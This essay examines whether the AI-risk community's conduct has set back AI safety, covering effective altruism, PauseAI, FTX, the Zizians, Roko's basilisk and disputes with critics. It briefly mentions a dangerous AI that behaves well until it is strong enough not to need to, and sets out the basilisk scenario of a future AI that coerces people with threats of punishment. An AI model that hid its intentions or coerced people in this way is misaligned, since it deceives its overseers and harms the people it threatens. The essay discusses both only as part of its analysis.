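# Whether the AI-risk community's own conduct could make AI safety efforts counterproductive

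## The movement and what "counterproductive" means

The AI-risk community is a loose network of researchers, forum writers, funders, policy groups and activists whose main concern is that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. Many of them speak of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They try to lower that risk through technical research, regulation or a halt to development. Since at least 2010 critics, often members themselves, have warned that the community's own behaviour could set the effort back. They point to behaviour ranging from insularity and hostility towards critics to scandal, disruptive protest and violence. Most of the warnings are that such behaviour could drive away people whose help the cause needs.

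### The groups

The oldest organisation in the network is the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to found in 2000 and which was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* describes a mailing list for transhumanists, people who hope to overcome human biological limits through technology. The teenage Yudkowsky wrote there alongside Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Nick Bostrom, later the author of *Superintelligence*. Members were optimistic and hoped to hasten the arrival of superhuman machines. Yudkowsky shared this enthusiasm at first, but now argues for stopping the development of such machines. In 2009 he started LessWrong, a forum about reasoning where much of the debate on AI risk has taken place.

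Much of the money has come from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to look for ways to do the most good. Its largest funder in this area is Open Philanthropy, co-founded by Holden Karnofsky and renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a LessWrong post that counts events in the field's history, calls Open Philanthropy "the donor that started it all".

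Other members, now including Karnofsky, work inside the companies that build the most capable systems. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview from July 2025, he explained his move to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, where his wife is a co-founder and the president. He acknowledged that many people think taking such a job is unethical in itself. The field has still shifted towards this kind of work. *A genealogy of AI safety* found that foundations and strategy fell from 67% of the field's events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety rose to about 60%, and that Anthropic was the best-connected organisation.

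Policy groups address governments and the public. The best known is the Future of Life Institute, whose open letter of March 2023 called for a pause in training the most powerful systems. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April on a declaration of AI policy priorities that the institute's head of communications was promoting. Its endorsers included Steve Bannon, Bernie Sanders, labour unions and a conservative think tank, and the newspaper noted that these allies do not necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears. They are partners of the AI-risk community, not members, though a hostile observer may not make that distinction.

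The movement also includes protest groups. According to Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, and the Future of Life Institute is now its largest single funder. PauseAI asks for a temporary pause in training the most powerful general systems. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes it as a network of local organisations, with Holly Elmore leading the American one and Joseph Miller the British one. A commenter on PauseAI's 2026 funding appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, described the local chapters as mostly self-sufficient.

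Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024. Both had taken part in PauseAI, but they wanted illegal civil disobedience, which PauseAI rejects. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. Stop AI later protested at OpenAI's offices, and police arrested Reichstadter. The group says that it removed both founders in 2025 and that it has always adhered to non-violence. It now has five co-leaders.

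Nobody commands all of these people. Elmore could expel two activists, but she could not stop them from setting up a rival group whose name newspaper readers easily confuse with her own group's. Transformer notes that she has become increasingly critical of the effective altruists and safety researchers among whom she started. Parts of the movement also disagree about whether popular campaigning helps at all. Some theorists write as if the community were a single agent. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, do so openly, as an idealisation that lets them ask which collective strategy would work best. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it does not suit the study of misconduct, since a single agent could simply decide to behave. When a critic says that "the movement" did something, some part of it did, usually without the rest knowing and sometimes against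 their wishes.

### Costly conduct and a net counterproductive movement

The complaint that the AI-risk community hurts its own cause can mean two things. It can mean that some of the community's conduct is *harmful*, leaving the cause worse off than the same movement would have left it without that conduct, or that the movement is *net counterproductive*, leaving the cause worse off than if the movement had never existed. Almost any large movement includes some harmful conduct. Very few people who point to an example have even tried to show that the cause would do better without the movement.

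An invented example with round numbers makes the gap visible. Suppose that a good law on AI has a 20% chance of passing if no movement campaigns for it, and a 40% chance if one does. Suppose also that the movement's loose habits expose it to a scandal, and that a scandal would cut the law's chance to 10%. If the probability of scandal is *q*, the law's overall chance is

40 × (1 − *q*) + 10 × *q* = 40 − 30*q* per cent.

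| Probability of scandal | Chance of the law | Cost of the conduct | Movement's net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0 points | +20 points |
| 10% | 37% | 3 points | +17 points |
| two in three | 20% | 20 points | 0 |
| certain | 10% | 30 points | −10 points |

At a 10% risk of scandal, the habits lower the law's chance by 3 points, which is a good reason to change them, but the movement still raises it by 17 overall. The movement's net effect falls to zero only when the risk of scandal reaches two in three. It can do net harm only because the invented scandal lowers the law's chance by more than the movement had raised it. If the scandal had cut that chance to 25% instead of 10%, the movement would have helped on balance even with scandal certain, although the conduct would then have lowered the chance by 15 points.

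Whether the movement counts as counterproductive also depends on when we judge it. After the scandal, the law's chance of passing is 10%, half of what it would have been with no movement, so a critic can truthfully say that the movement left its cause worse off. But its founders still made a good bet, because the risk of scandal was only 10% when they started.

Nobody has such figures for the real community. The "no movement" baseline is especially hard to estimate, because other people might have raised the same alarm later, perhaps in a different style. The harm from a single piece of conduct is easier to study, because the comparison holds the rest of the movement fixed.

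### Four premises

Whichever conduct a critic has in mind, the argument that it hurts the cause through other people's reactions needs four things to be true:

1. The conduct happens.
2. Outsiders attribute it to the movement, or to the cause, and not only to the person who did it.
3. They change what they do as a result.
4. The resulting loss exceeds whatever the conduct gained.

The first is usually the easiest to establish, but a vivid case is not enough. There will always be some bad behaviour in a network of this size, so a critic also has to show how common or how serious it is.

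How readily people blame the whole movement for a misdeed depends on how well they know the field. Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who studies anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that people easily conflate groups that want regulation or a pause with those that would destroy technology by force. Elmore expects this confusion to fade as the public learns more, and thinks people will find it "not so easy to paint [all of us] with one brush". If she is right, the same misdeed should damage the movement less in a few years than it does now. She has an obvious interest in that forecast, and greater public attention could also give each misdeed a larger audience.

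Evidence for the third premise is the hardest to get. A legislator who finds activists strange but still votes for their bill has done them no harm. To show harm, one has to know what legislators, researchers, donors or voters would otherwise have done, and a rude headline or an angry post doesn't establish that. The 2026 declaration gives some reason to doubt that reactions are always strong. Unions and populist politicians have their own grievances against AI companies, and such allies may care rather little about how the AI-risk community behaves. Officials who rely on the community's experts for advice probably care more.

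As for the last premise, conduct that repels some people often attracts others, and precautions have drawbacks. Suppose that ruling out scandal in the invented movement would have required vetting so strict that volunteers stayed away and the law's chance of passing reached only 35%. The loose habits would then have been the better choice, because they gave the law a 37% chance even with the risk of scandal. In the definition of costly conduct, "the same movement without that conduct" therefore has to mean a movement that could have existed.

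### Harm from technical results

Other writers argue that safety work does harm through its results, however well the people who do it behave. In the simplest version of this argument, the harm comes from making AI more useful. Sterri and Skjelbred point to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. Safety researchers developed it to make models do what people want. It has arguably been crucial in making AI systems reliably useful and therefore commercially successful. That success pays for the next, more powerful generation.

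In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) describe a different mechanism, in which preventing accidents makes a ban on dangerous AI research less likely. They think accidents that frighten the world into acting are one of the likelier routes to such a ban. They imagine a system in 2030 that could destroy a small city. A safety technology stops it, nobody is alarmed, research continues, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the old safeguard and destroys humanity. They do not conclude that anyone should let a given accident happen, since preventing it averts the direct harm and may barely change the odds of a ban. They suggest putting more effort into using accidents and near-accidents to build support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that it is doubtful whether raising the risk of serious accidents is permissible when the later benefit is uncertain. They add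 that useful warnings may never come, because a dangerous system might behave well until it is strong enough that it no longer needs to.

The most sweeping argument of this kind comes from Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*. A climber who is sure to fall asks for chalk. The chalk will help her to climb higher and will not prevent the fall, so it is kinder to refuse. By analogy, if a serious AI failure is certain, if failures get worse as systems get more powerful, and if safety measures postpone the first failure until systems are more powerful, then safety measures make the expected outcome worse. The authors offer this as a puzzle and sort the possible replies by the premise they attack:

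- Optimists deny that failure is certain.
- Mitigators accept a fall but want to cushion it, so that a later failure need not be a worse one.
- Holists look beyond the first failure, for instance to what people learn from it or to the good that AI does in the meantime.

The authors argue against the optimists that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, that near-perfect safety is far harder to achieve than damage, and that even if safeguards and dangers are evenly matched, the safeguards will at some point fail. These are good reasons to expect failures over a long enough period, but weaker reasons to be certain of them. The argument relies on that certainty, because if safety work has a fair chance of preventing the disaster altogether, that chance must be included in the calculation.

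Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on LessWrong, makes a narrower claim in an essay excerpted in *Quotes*, a forum compilation of remarks on how safety work can backfire. Dai argues that company leaders and officials will hold back a system while it has problems they can understand, so solving those problems brings the release forward and leaves less time to work on the problems they cannot see.

Human feedback would make chatbots easier to sell even if every safety researcher were modest, open and law-abiding. Conversely, a fraud or an assault can damage the cause even if all of the community's technical work is sound. Evidence that technical work has backfired is therefore not evidence that misconduct has done harm, or vice versa, although an assessment of whether the movement has been net counterproductive can include both.

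### How insiders rate the danger

Members of the community discuss both kinds. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, 2026), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in June, lists the downsides that Schmied takes seriously. Most concern policies and technical results: bad regulation, power in too few hands, a false sense of security, control measures that harm AI systems that might deserve moral consideration, and faster progress in AI. Under the last, he notes that safety activity contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The two entries about conduct are that activism can polarise people against the cause, and that growth and "mainstreaming" can erode the community's integrity and standards of reasoning.

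Schmied puts the chance that the movement has been net positive so far at "maybe 60%", a figure he holds very loosely. He also sets aside the worry about "crying wolf", that the movement will lose credibility if predictions of doom fail, because many safety people are no longer so confidently gloomy. That reply works only if outsiders can tell the quiet majority from the loudest voices, which is the issue the second premise raises.

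The list opens with a remark Karnofsky made in the 80,000 Hours interview. The host, Rob Wiblin, had asked whether people working on a well-defined safety project could be about 60% confident that it did good, or whether the odds were more like 51 to 49. Karnofsky said they were even closer to 50-50. He gave personal friction as part of the reason, saying he had heard many stories like "this person does great safety work, but they really annoyed this one person". He thinks the danger is greater in AI than in global health, because for almost any aim in AI, some coalition wants the opposite.

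Karnofsky's main reason was instead that it is hard to foresee how any action will affect billions of years of history, and he said that handing out malaria nets would look just as uncertain by that measure. When Wiblin proposed judging the work over the next 20 to 50 years, Karnofsky agreed that 60 to 40 becomes more reasonable as the scope narrows. His near-even odds therefore mostly reflect uncertainty about the far future, and only in small part how his colleagues behave.

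A commenter on Schmied's post suggested adding that people persuaded by the arguments for AI risk might turn to violence if they decide that only extreme action can avert disaster. By then, police had accused a 20-year-old of trying to firebomb the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

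## Association with crankery and scandal

In August 2010, a graduate student in pure mathematics argued in a LessWrong post, *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, that Eliezer Yudkowsky had increased existential risk through the way he talked about his own importance. The post explains more carefully than most later complaints how an advocate's low credibility might hurt a cause.

### The 2010 argument

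The student started from a goal that most readers of the forum shared, which was to get more people to think seriously about existential risk. The argument then ran as follows:

1. A listener who finds one of a speaker's claims incredible marks down the speaker's other claims as well, and perhaps the cause the speaker stands for. This happens whether or not the claim is true.
2. The reaction is stronger when the claim looks like a bid for status, because people distrust anyone who seems to want more standing than they have earned.
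3. Some of Yudkowsky's statements looked like such bids.
4. Able people who came across them were therefore less inclined to think about existential risk than if they had never heard of him.
5. Other people, who had not heard the statements themselves, kept away so that nobody would associate them with such claims.

The student's main example was Yudkowsky's answer when asked what would happen if a meteorite hit him. Michael Vassar, a colleague at SIAI, would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety", and another colleague, Marcello Herreshoff, was to recognise a second Yudkowsky if one turned up. Yudkowsky knew of nobody else who could do that. Listeners would easily take this to mean that his work was worth more to humanity than almost anyone else's, which they had no way to check even if it was true. A commenter was waiting for someone to bring up another remark,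 that parents who don't sign their children up for cryonics (freezing after death in the hope of later revival) are lousy parents.

The student's evidence for the fourth step was that most of the bright people they had met who knew of Yudkowsky did not find him credible. That is a small and haphazard sample, and it can't show how those people would have felt about existential risk if they had first heard of it from someone else.

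The student also drew a much stronger conclusion, that donating to SIAI probably made existential risk worse on balance. Carl Shulman, another LessWrong writer, accepted that SIAI had done the idea's reputation some harm but thought its overall effect was positive. The student advised donors to withhold their money and tell SIAI that they would give it if, and only if, its staff took great care to avoid incredible claims. This advice relied only on the harm that both writers accepted, but if Shulman was right, following it would leave a useful organisation short of money while donors waited for it to change.

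### The replies

Some commenters thought that the proposed caution would be dishonest, or would look dishonest. One pointed out that SIAI was asking for donations, so a donor would eventually ask Yudkowsky whether he thought its work was worth more than anything else they could fund, and asked what he was supposed to say if he did. The student answered that organisations ordinarily keep some opinions to themselves until somebody asks. A fundraiser also doesn't need to claim that an organisation does the most valuable work in the world, because it can make the best use of an extra donation without doing so. Another commenter used to wince when interviewers asked Yudkowsky awkward questions, expecting him to back away from his views. He answered directly and came across as reasonable, and the commenter would have stopped listening if he had waffled.

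Others questioned whether everyone's opinion mattered. As the student understood him, Vassar thought anyone put off by such remarks was too irrational to be useful. A commenter preferred a few very good allies to many lukewarm ones, and cared more about the top 5% of listeners than the average. A newcomer to the subject suggested that someone who thinks you are mad is no less likely to donate than someone who has never heard of you. On that view, a strange claim does little harm, because the people it repels would not have donated anyway.

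This is a serious objection to the student's fourth step, which concerns the average listener. At least one person in the discussion had come to the subject because Yudkowsky's writing impressed him, and the student agreed that such people existed. But the objection holds only if the movement needs nothing from the people it repels. One reply listed people it would need, including legislators, officials who run research funding, technology investors, military decision-makers and young people choosing a career. The student added that plenty of very intelligent people are closed-minded about odd ideas and could still do useful research. A bad reputation among legislators does far less harm to a movement trying to recruit a dozen mathematicians than to one that wants a law passed, and since 2010 the AI-risk community has moved from the first goal towards the second.

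One sceptic thought the problem was more basic than presentation. Epidemiologists sound credible because they have to justify their claims to reviewers and funding bodies, and SIAI was not under that pressure. If this is right, more tactful wording would not have addressed the cause.

In February 2014 the student added a note at the top of the post, saying that the post had relied on a "somewhat unrepresentative picture of SIAI". The note said the concerns were legitimate but less important than they had seemed, and that they did not apply to the organisation as it was by then. This withdrew much of the case against SIAI, but not the claim that advocates can put people off a cause by saying things that are hard to believe. The student's best evidence for that claim was the reactions of acquaintances.

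### Strange claims, bad forecasts and crimes

Critics tend to conflate three things that harm the movement's reputation: some of its claims sound strange but may be true, some of its predictions have been wrong or too confident, and some people associated with it have done wrong.

Distrusting strange claims is sensible, since most of them are false. The movement can't avoid this distrust altogether, because its central claim, that machines might wipe out humanity, was itself among the strangest. But it can avoid adding to the distrust with unnecessary remarks about cryonics or about who should save the planet. Early members worried about this a good deal. *How to improve the public perception of the SIAI and LW?*, written by a LessWrong user no later than March 2011, describes how an influential enemy might portray the community as a cult, with a heaven and a hell, a scorn for mainstream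 experts and a habit of frightening people into donating. The proposed remedies included using less jargon, opening SIAI's accounts, separating the forum from SIAI, and paying independent experts to review SIAI's work. A commenter noted that after ten years SIAI could not point to a single article in a peer-reviewed journal, but thought it was nearly a decade ahead of the published literature on machine ethics, partly because it had not spent time writing for journals. If so, SIAI seemed strange partly because it had put faster progress ahead of publishing.

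Commenters on the 2010 post disagreed about how cult-like the community looked. One went through two published checklists for identifying cults and concluded that LessWrong probably was one. Another went through the same lists and found that only one item on the first applied strongly and none on the second did.

Overconfidence is different, because listeners have good reason to discount a forecaster after a run of bad forecasts. Critics of Yudkowsky's forecasting record accuse him of overconfidence, and the student had objected to his degree of certainty as well as to his claims. Forecasters can avoid overconfidence by stating their real degree of doubt, but this can also hurt their credibility. A programmer in the discussion said that non-technical colleagues complained about how often he used "maybe" and "probably", as if hedging showed a weak character.

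A crime by an associate of the AI-risk community has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, so rejecting the community's warning because of it is guilt by association. Outsiders may still learn something from the crime about the people who trusted the associate. A donor is entitled to ask how a movement that prides itself on careful reasoning chose its associates, and to withhold her money if she dislikes the answer, without changing her mind about AI.

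### FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, publicly promoted effective altruism and became one of its major donors. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and its charitable foundation, which had been expected to become one of the movement's largest funders, closed. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

He committed the fraud, so any harmful conduct by the movement could only be its own part in the affair, such as celebrating him, relying on his money, or, as critics alleged in 2023, disregarding warnings about his behaviour. The loss of his donations is separate from the loss of reputation. The movement would not have had that money without the association, although it had made plans that depended on it.

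In December 2022, the research group Rethink Priorities and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs much of the movement's shared activity, surveyed members about the collapse of FTX. Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* reports that satisfaction with the community fell by a small but statistically significant amount, and that around half of respondents had new concerns about its norms, leaders or central organisations. A June 2023 summary, *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, puts the fall at 0.5 to 1 point on a ten-point scale, to about 7.5. More than 30% had substantially lost trust in the movement's leaders or public figures.

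Whether that change is small depends on how one reads the scale. Very unhappy members leave and don't fill in surveys, so scores rarely go far below 7, and a one-point change is a large part of the range people use. Among 951 people with ratings for both before and after the collapse, 43% were less satisfied afterwards and 4% were more satisfied. A year later, Rethink Priorities' *Updates on community health survey results* reported that trust in key organisations was slightly lower again, and that 41% of respondents at least somewhat agreed that the movement had a leadership vacuum, while 22% disagreed.

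Members' behaviour changed, as did their survey answers. *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* (October 2023) compares public data from before and after the bankruptcy, including new pledges to Giving What We Can, whose members promise to donate part of their income, and gifts through EA Funds, which pools donations and makes grants.

| Measure | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
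| New Giving What We Can pledges | 2022 level | about 70% lower in 2023 |
| Newsletter subscribers | gain of 289 a month | loss of 153 a month |
| Monthly donors to EA Funds | above the previous year's level in every month since 2017 | about 20% below the previous year's level by September 2023 |
| Rise in donors from November to December | 36% on average over five years | 6% in 2022 |
| Money given through EA Funds, January to September | 2022 level | 23% lower in 2023 |

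The same analysis cites a survey result that its author thought was under-discussed: 38% of members said the crisis had made them less likely to associate with effective altruism. But attendance at the movement's London conference rose, and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and directs many people towards work on AI, saw no large effect in its own figures.

These numbers show a decline that began when FTX failed, but not how much of it was due to disgrace. The collapse also removed money for outreach, which would reduce new newsletter subscriptions even if nobody thought worse of the movement. Other troubles followed within months, including a sexual misconduct case involving a prominent member and an old offensive email by Nick Bostrom. A general fall in cryptocurrency prices is a less likely cause, because Bitcoin had already lost about two thirds of its value before the figures turned.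 The analysis deliberately leaves open how much each cause contributed. Disillusionment probably explains part of the fall in pledges, since promising to give away income is a personal commitment and 38% had just said they were backing away, but nobody has measured how much.

The general public barely noticed the FTX scandal's link to effective altruism. Rethink Priorities surveyed students between November 2022 and February 2023, and of the 233 who had encountered effective altruism, 13 mentioned FTX or its founder. Among American adults who knew of the movement, about 1% brought up FTX. Some may have thought less of the movement without saying so, since the surveys asked what effective altruism was or where people had heard of it, not whether anything about it bothered them. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* reports polling from May 2022 to October 2023 that gave no sign that the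 scandal had made the movement much better known.

In early 2025 Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults. Twelve per cent said they had heard of effective altruism, but 8% said the same of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. After checking whether people could explain effective altruism, the researchers put real awareness at 1–2%. Of those people, 65–70% had a positive view of the movement and 20–28% a negative one. Among those who passed the stricter test of awareness, people who had also heard of FTX rated the movement 4.4 on average, against 5.6 for those who had not. The difference is statistically significant and consistent with the scandal having damaged the movement's reputation. But 1–2% of 5,600 is only about 60 to 110 people, and those who follow financial scandals may be more critical in general.

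The opinions that matter most to the AI-risk community are those of a few thousand officials, researchers and donors, and there is little evidence of what they think. The June 2023 summary includes informal reports from fundraisers for effective altruist organisations that a couple of significant donors had become more cautious about paying for movement-building, while fundraising for particular causes had hardly suffered. The summary also relays a report that people who work in policy were "unusually spooked". It calls this plausible, though one of its compilers suspected that effective altruists in policy jobs overestimate how much their colleagues care. A commenter asked whether anyone had surveyed technology workers, machine-learning researchers or academics at leading universities, and was told that nobody seemed to be planning to.

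So the scandal probably did most of its damage among people who already identified with the movement. That still hurts AI safety, which has relied on effective altruism for money and recruits. The student in 2010 was worried instead about outsiders who would refuse to consider the idea.

### The Zizians

The Zizians, as outsiders call them, are a small group around Jack "Ziz" LaSota. They grew out of the rationalist scene around LessWrong and its offshoots, and had publicly fallen out with the scene's main organisations before the first of the deaths now linked to them. ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026) describes them as very bright young computer scientists who seem to hold radical views on AI, gender identity, veganism and animal rights.

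Investigators have linked the group to six deaths. In 2022 a member died during an attack on a landlord in California, and the landlord was later killed. On New Year's Eve that year, Rita and Richard Zajko, the parents of another member, died in a shooting at their home in Pennsylvania. In January 2025 a shootout during a traffic stop in Vermont killed David Maland, a US Border Patrol agent, and Felix Bauckholt, a member. Police in Maryland arrested LaSota, Michelle Zajko and Daniel Blank the following month.

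*A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (The Independent, 2026) reported that seven people with ties to the group were in jail in three states and that none of the criminal cases had reached trial. In June 2026, Pennsylvania prosecutors charged Michelle Zajko with murdering her parents, which she denies. Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murder in Vermont and could face the death penalty. LaSota denies, through her attorneys, that she and her friends formed a cult. In November, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) reported that she would represent herself against a federal gun charge.

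No published survey appears to have measured what these events did to the reputation of AI safety. The closest is a 2025 survey by Rethink Priorities, conducted from February to April, just after the Vermont shootout and the arrests. Among people who knew of effective altruism, attitudes toward it were not reliably different from those of the previous summer's respondents. Among people who did not know of it and read a short description, approval fell slightly, to 57%. That drop probably has another cause, since people who had never heard of the movement are unlikely to have associated it with the Zizians. These results are evidence against a large, immediate effect on the wider public, but they don't rule out a smaller one, or one confined to the Bay Area, where the Zizians were best known.

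Outsiders also have less reason to blame the movement for the Zizian deaths than for FTX. Effective altruist organisations took Bankman-Fried's money and gave him a platform, while the Zizians had no backing from the institutions they had turned against. A critic who attributes the deaths to the movement's conduct would have to identify something the wider community did, such as tolerating dangerous people at its events or teaching ideas that pushed unstable members towards violence. Critics might be able to show this, but they would need more evidence than a shared interest in AI.

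### Acceptance despite the disrepute

Disrepute seems not to have stuck to the cause as firmly as the student feared, since respectable people did not go on avoiding it. On 30 May 2023, six months after the FTX bankruptcy, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent scientists in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

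Company leaders and employees have since gone further. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry coordinate on how fast it advances. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him. NDTV reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in the same month with a warning that AI could kill all humans.

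This record rules out the strongest version of the 2010 worry, that advocates who lacked credibility would make the whole subject untouchable. But the student claimed only that more people would have taken up the problem if it had had better advocates, and that could still be true. Capable mathematicians may have stayed away for a decade, even though the subject was widely accepted by 2023. If safety research takes a long time, that delay could matter.

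The early advocates deserve part of the credit. Shane Legg, who had written on the same transhumanist mailing list as Yudkowsky, signed the 2023 statement as a co-founder of DeepMind. Altman said in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in building general AI and had helped DeepMind to find funding. Yudkowsky now opposes the race to build the technology, but his influence on it, which Altman praised, shows that his style attracted some of the people who later mattered most. Several of the company heads who signed had known the argument for years, so their signatures are weak evidence that its reputation had improved among people new to it.

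Hinton is a better test, because he had long been eminent and had not belonged to the movement. He told the New York Times in May 2023 that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He cited the progress of the systems as his reason. The timing of the wider shift fits this explanation. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX failed, and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. The arguments about AI risk had by then circulated for more than a decade and had not changed much.

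Better AI therefore seems to be the main reason acceptance came when it did. The early advocates probably influenced its form, since people who wanted to act on a new worry could draw on existing organisations, research and a ready-made statement. FTX collapsed in the same month that ChatGPT was released, which makes it hard to measure how the scandal affected the cause of AI safety. Interest rose after ChatGPT, but it might have risen further without the fraud.

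Scientists could sign the one-sentence statement about extinction without endorsing effective altruism, LessWrong or Yudkowsky. They could accept the warning and keep their distance from the people who had been giving it, much as 38% of effective altruists distanced themselves from the name after FTX. Where people can separate a claim from its first advocates this easily, a scandal mostly harms the advocates, who lose donors, recruits and the chance to advise governments.

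## Hostile reactions to unwelcome analyses

Hostility towards critics can damage a movement from within. When a group punishes criticism, its mistakes go uncorrected for longer, and its critics leave, fall silent or become opponents. Missing a correction only matters if the criticism was right, but the group can't find that out once it has scared the critic away.

Several quite different reactions get called hostile:

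- *Suppression*: someone with power over a forum, a job or a grant stops a criticism from appearing, or stops others from discussing it.
- *Social punishment*: critics can publish, but pay for it in insults, lost friends or lost work.
- *Vigorous disagreement*: people attack the argument, perhaps rudely, and the critic's standing survives.
- *Neglect*: nobody who could act on the criticism answers it.

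Suppressing critics or punishing them socially deters others from speaking up, while ignoring a valid criticism leaves the error uncorrected but doesn't intimidate anyone. Vigorous disagreement is not evidence that the community is hostile to unwelcome analyses, because some criticisms are wrong and need to be rebutted.

### The basilisk ban

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko posted an argument against the kind of AI that Yudkowsky hoped to see built, a machine that would pursue what humanity would want on reflection. *Roko's basilisk*, the forum's wiki article on the affair, gives the reasoning, which went roughly like this:

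1. Such a machine would do so much good that it would want people to create it as soon as possible.
2. It could give them a reason to hurry by committing itself to punish anyone who had known about existential risk and had not given all their disposable income to reducing it.
3. A threat from the future only works on people who can foresee it, so the machine would single out those who had thought about this argument.
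4. Nobody should therefore build a machine of this kind.

The usual objection is that once the machine exists, punishing people would use up resources and couldn't change what they already did. Roko relied on a decision theory developed by Yudkowsky, in which agents that can predict each other's reasoning sometimes keep commitments to punish anyway. Other users immediately rejected the argument. Yudkowsky has since said that no human knows enough about a future machine to be blackmailed in this way, even if they tried to be.

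Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot and suppressed the discussion by deleting the post and its comments and banning the topic from the forum for several years. He did this because he regarded such arguments as information hazards, meaning information that harms the people who learn it, and not to protect his proposal from criticism. Roko had mentioned that someone at SIAI was having nightmares about the idea. Yudkowsky later wrote that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko. He had never thought that Roko's own scenario was right, but feared that some variant of it might be dangerous.

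Outsiders couldn't have known this. A few months later an anonymous editor at RationalWiki, a site that mocks pseudoscience, inferred from the ban that LessWrong's members believed the argument. The ban kept members from correcting this on their own forum, so RationalWiki remained the main source on the affair for years. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* explains that RationalWiki's editors also got the argument backwards, presenting it as a reason to give money to Yudkowsky's project. Slate and the webcomic xkcd picked up the story in 2014. A user in the LessWrong thread *Todays xkcd* remarked that Yudkowsky could hardly complain that people learned about the basilisk from RationalWiki after he had censored it on LessWrong.

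Critics still cite the ban on discussing the basilisk, although it has ended. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, an attack on Yudkowsky's co-written book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), cites the ban and treats the basilisk as a belief from his website.

Deletions also turned at least one user into an opponent. According to waitingforgodel's *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*, the user had promised to raise existential risk by 0.0001% whenever LessWrong censored a post or comment. Yudkowsky deleted a post, and 20 minutes later the user claimed to have carried out the threat. The method was to send emails, and perhaps make phone calls, supporting a law that the user thought conservatives would like and that would make a dangerous AI more likely to arrive before a safe one. If the 0.0001% meant an added chance of human extinction, it would amount to about 7,000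 expected deaths. There is no sign that the emails had any effect.

The ban on discussing the basilisk clearly made the community look ridiculous, and it spread an idea that would probably have been forgotten. It is harder to show that the ban hurt AI safety efforts, since nobody has identified a researcher, donor or official who would have helped if they had never heard of the basilisk.

### Angry supporters

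Most critics of the movement have been free to publish, and the hostility came afterwards. Ben Goertzel was trying to build artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. SIAI had helped fund his OpenCog project, had given him the title of Director of Research for a while, and still listed him as an adviser when he wrote *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* in October 2010. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies also published the essay.

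The "Scary Idea" was that anyone who builds an advanced AGI without something close to a proof of its safety will very probably end the human race. Goertzel couldn't find a clear written argument for it, so he put one together from what SIAI's supporters tended to say:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values could quickly end up with little respect for them.
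- An AGI above a certain level is fairly likely to improve itself so fast that people could not stop it.
- Unless its design was provably safe from the start, a machine that did this would probably not respect people's right to exist.

He found the first claim reasonably plausible but doubted the other three. He thought that human values had changed many times without collapsing and that the approach to human-level AGI would be gradual. He also suspected that no system efficient enough to be useful could be proven safe. He wanted researchers to build simple systems, such as artificial toddlers, and study their ethics by experiment. But he accepted that AGI might wipe out humanity in the worst case.

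Goertzel wrote the essay partly because of the response to an earlier post about his own project. Many readers influenced by SIAI had commented that they hoped his work would fail so that he wouldn't kill everybody. One told him that continuing without complete certainty of safety was "committing the Holocaust". Others sent him similar messages privately.

That was social punishment, but it came from sympathisers. Goertzel doubted that the person who mentioned the Holocaust had any direct tie to SIAI, and he praised the institute for inviting people who strongly disagreed with it to speak at its conferences. The essay itself got a more reasoned response. In a LessWrong thread about it, titled *Ben Goertzel*, one user replied that Goertzel had misunderstood the point about fragile values. The user said the worry was less that roughly human values would drift once they were in a machine than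 that programmers underestimated how hard it is to put them there. In January 2012 SIAI's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, began a public debate with Goertzel. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) starts by listing what the two agreed on.

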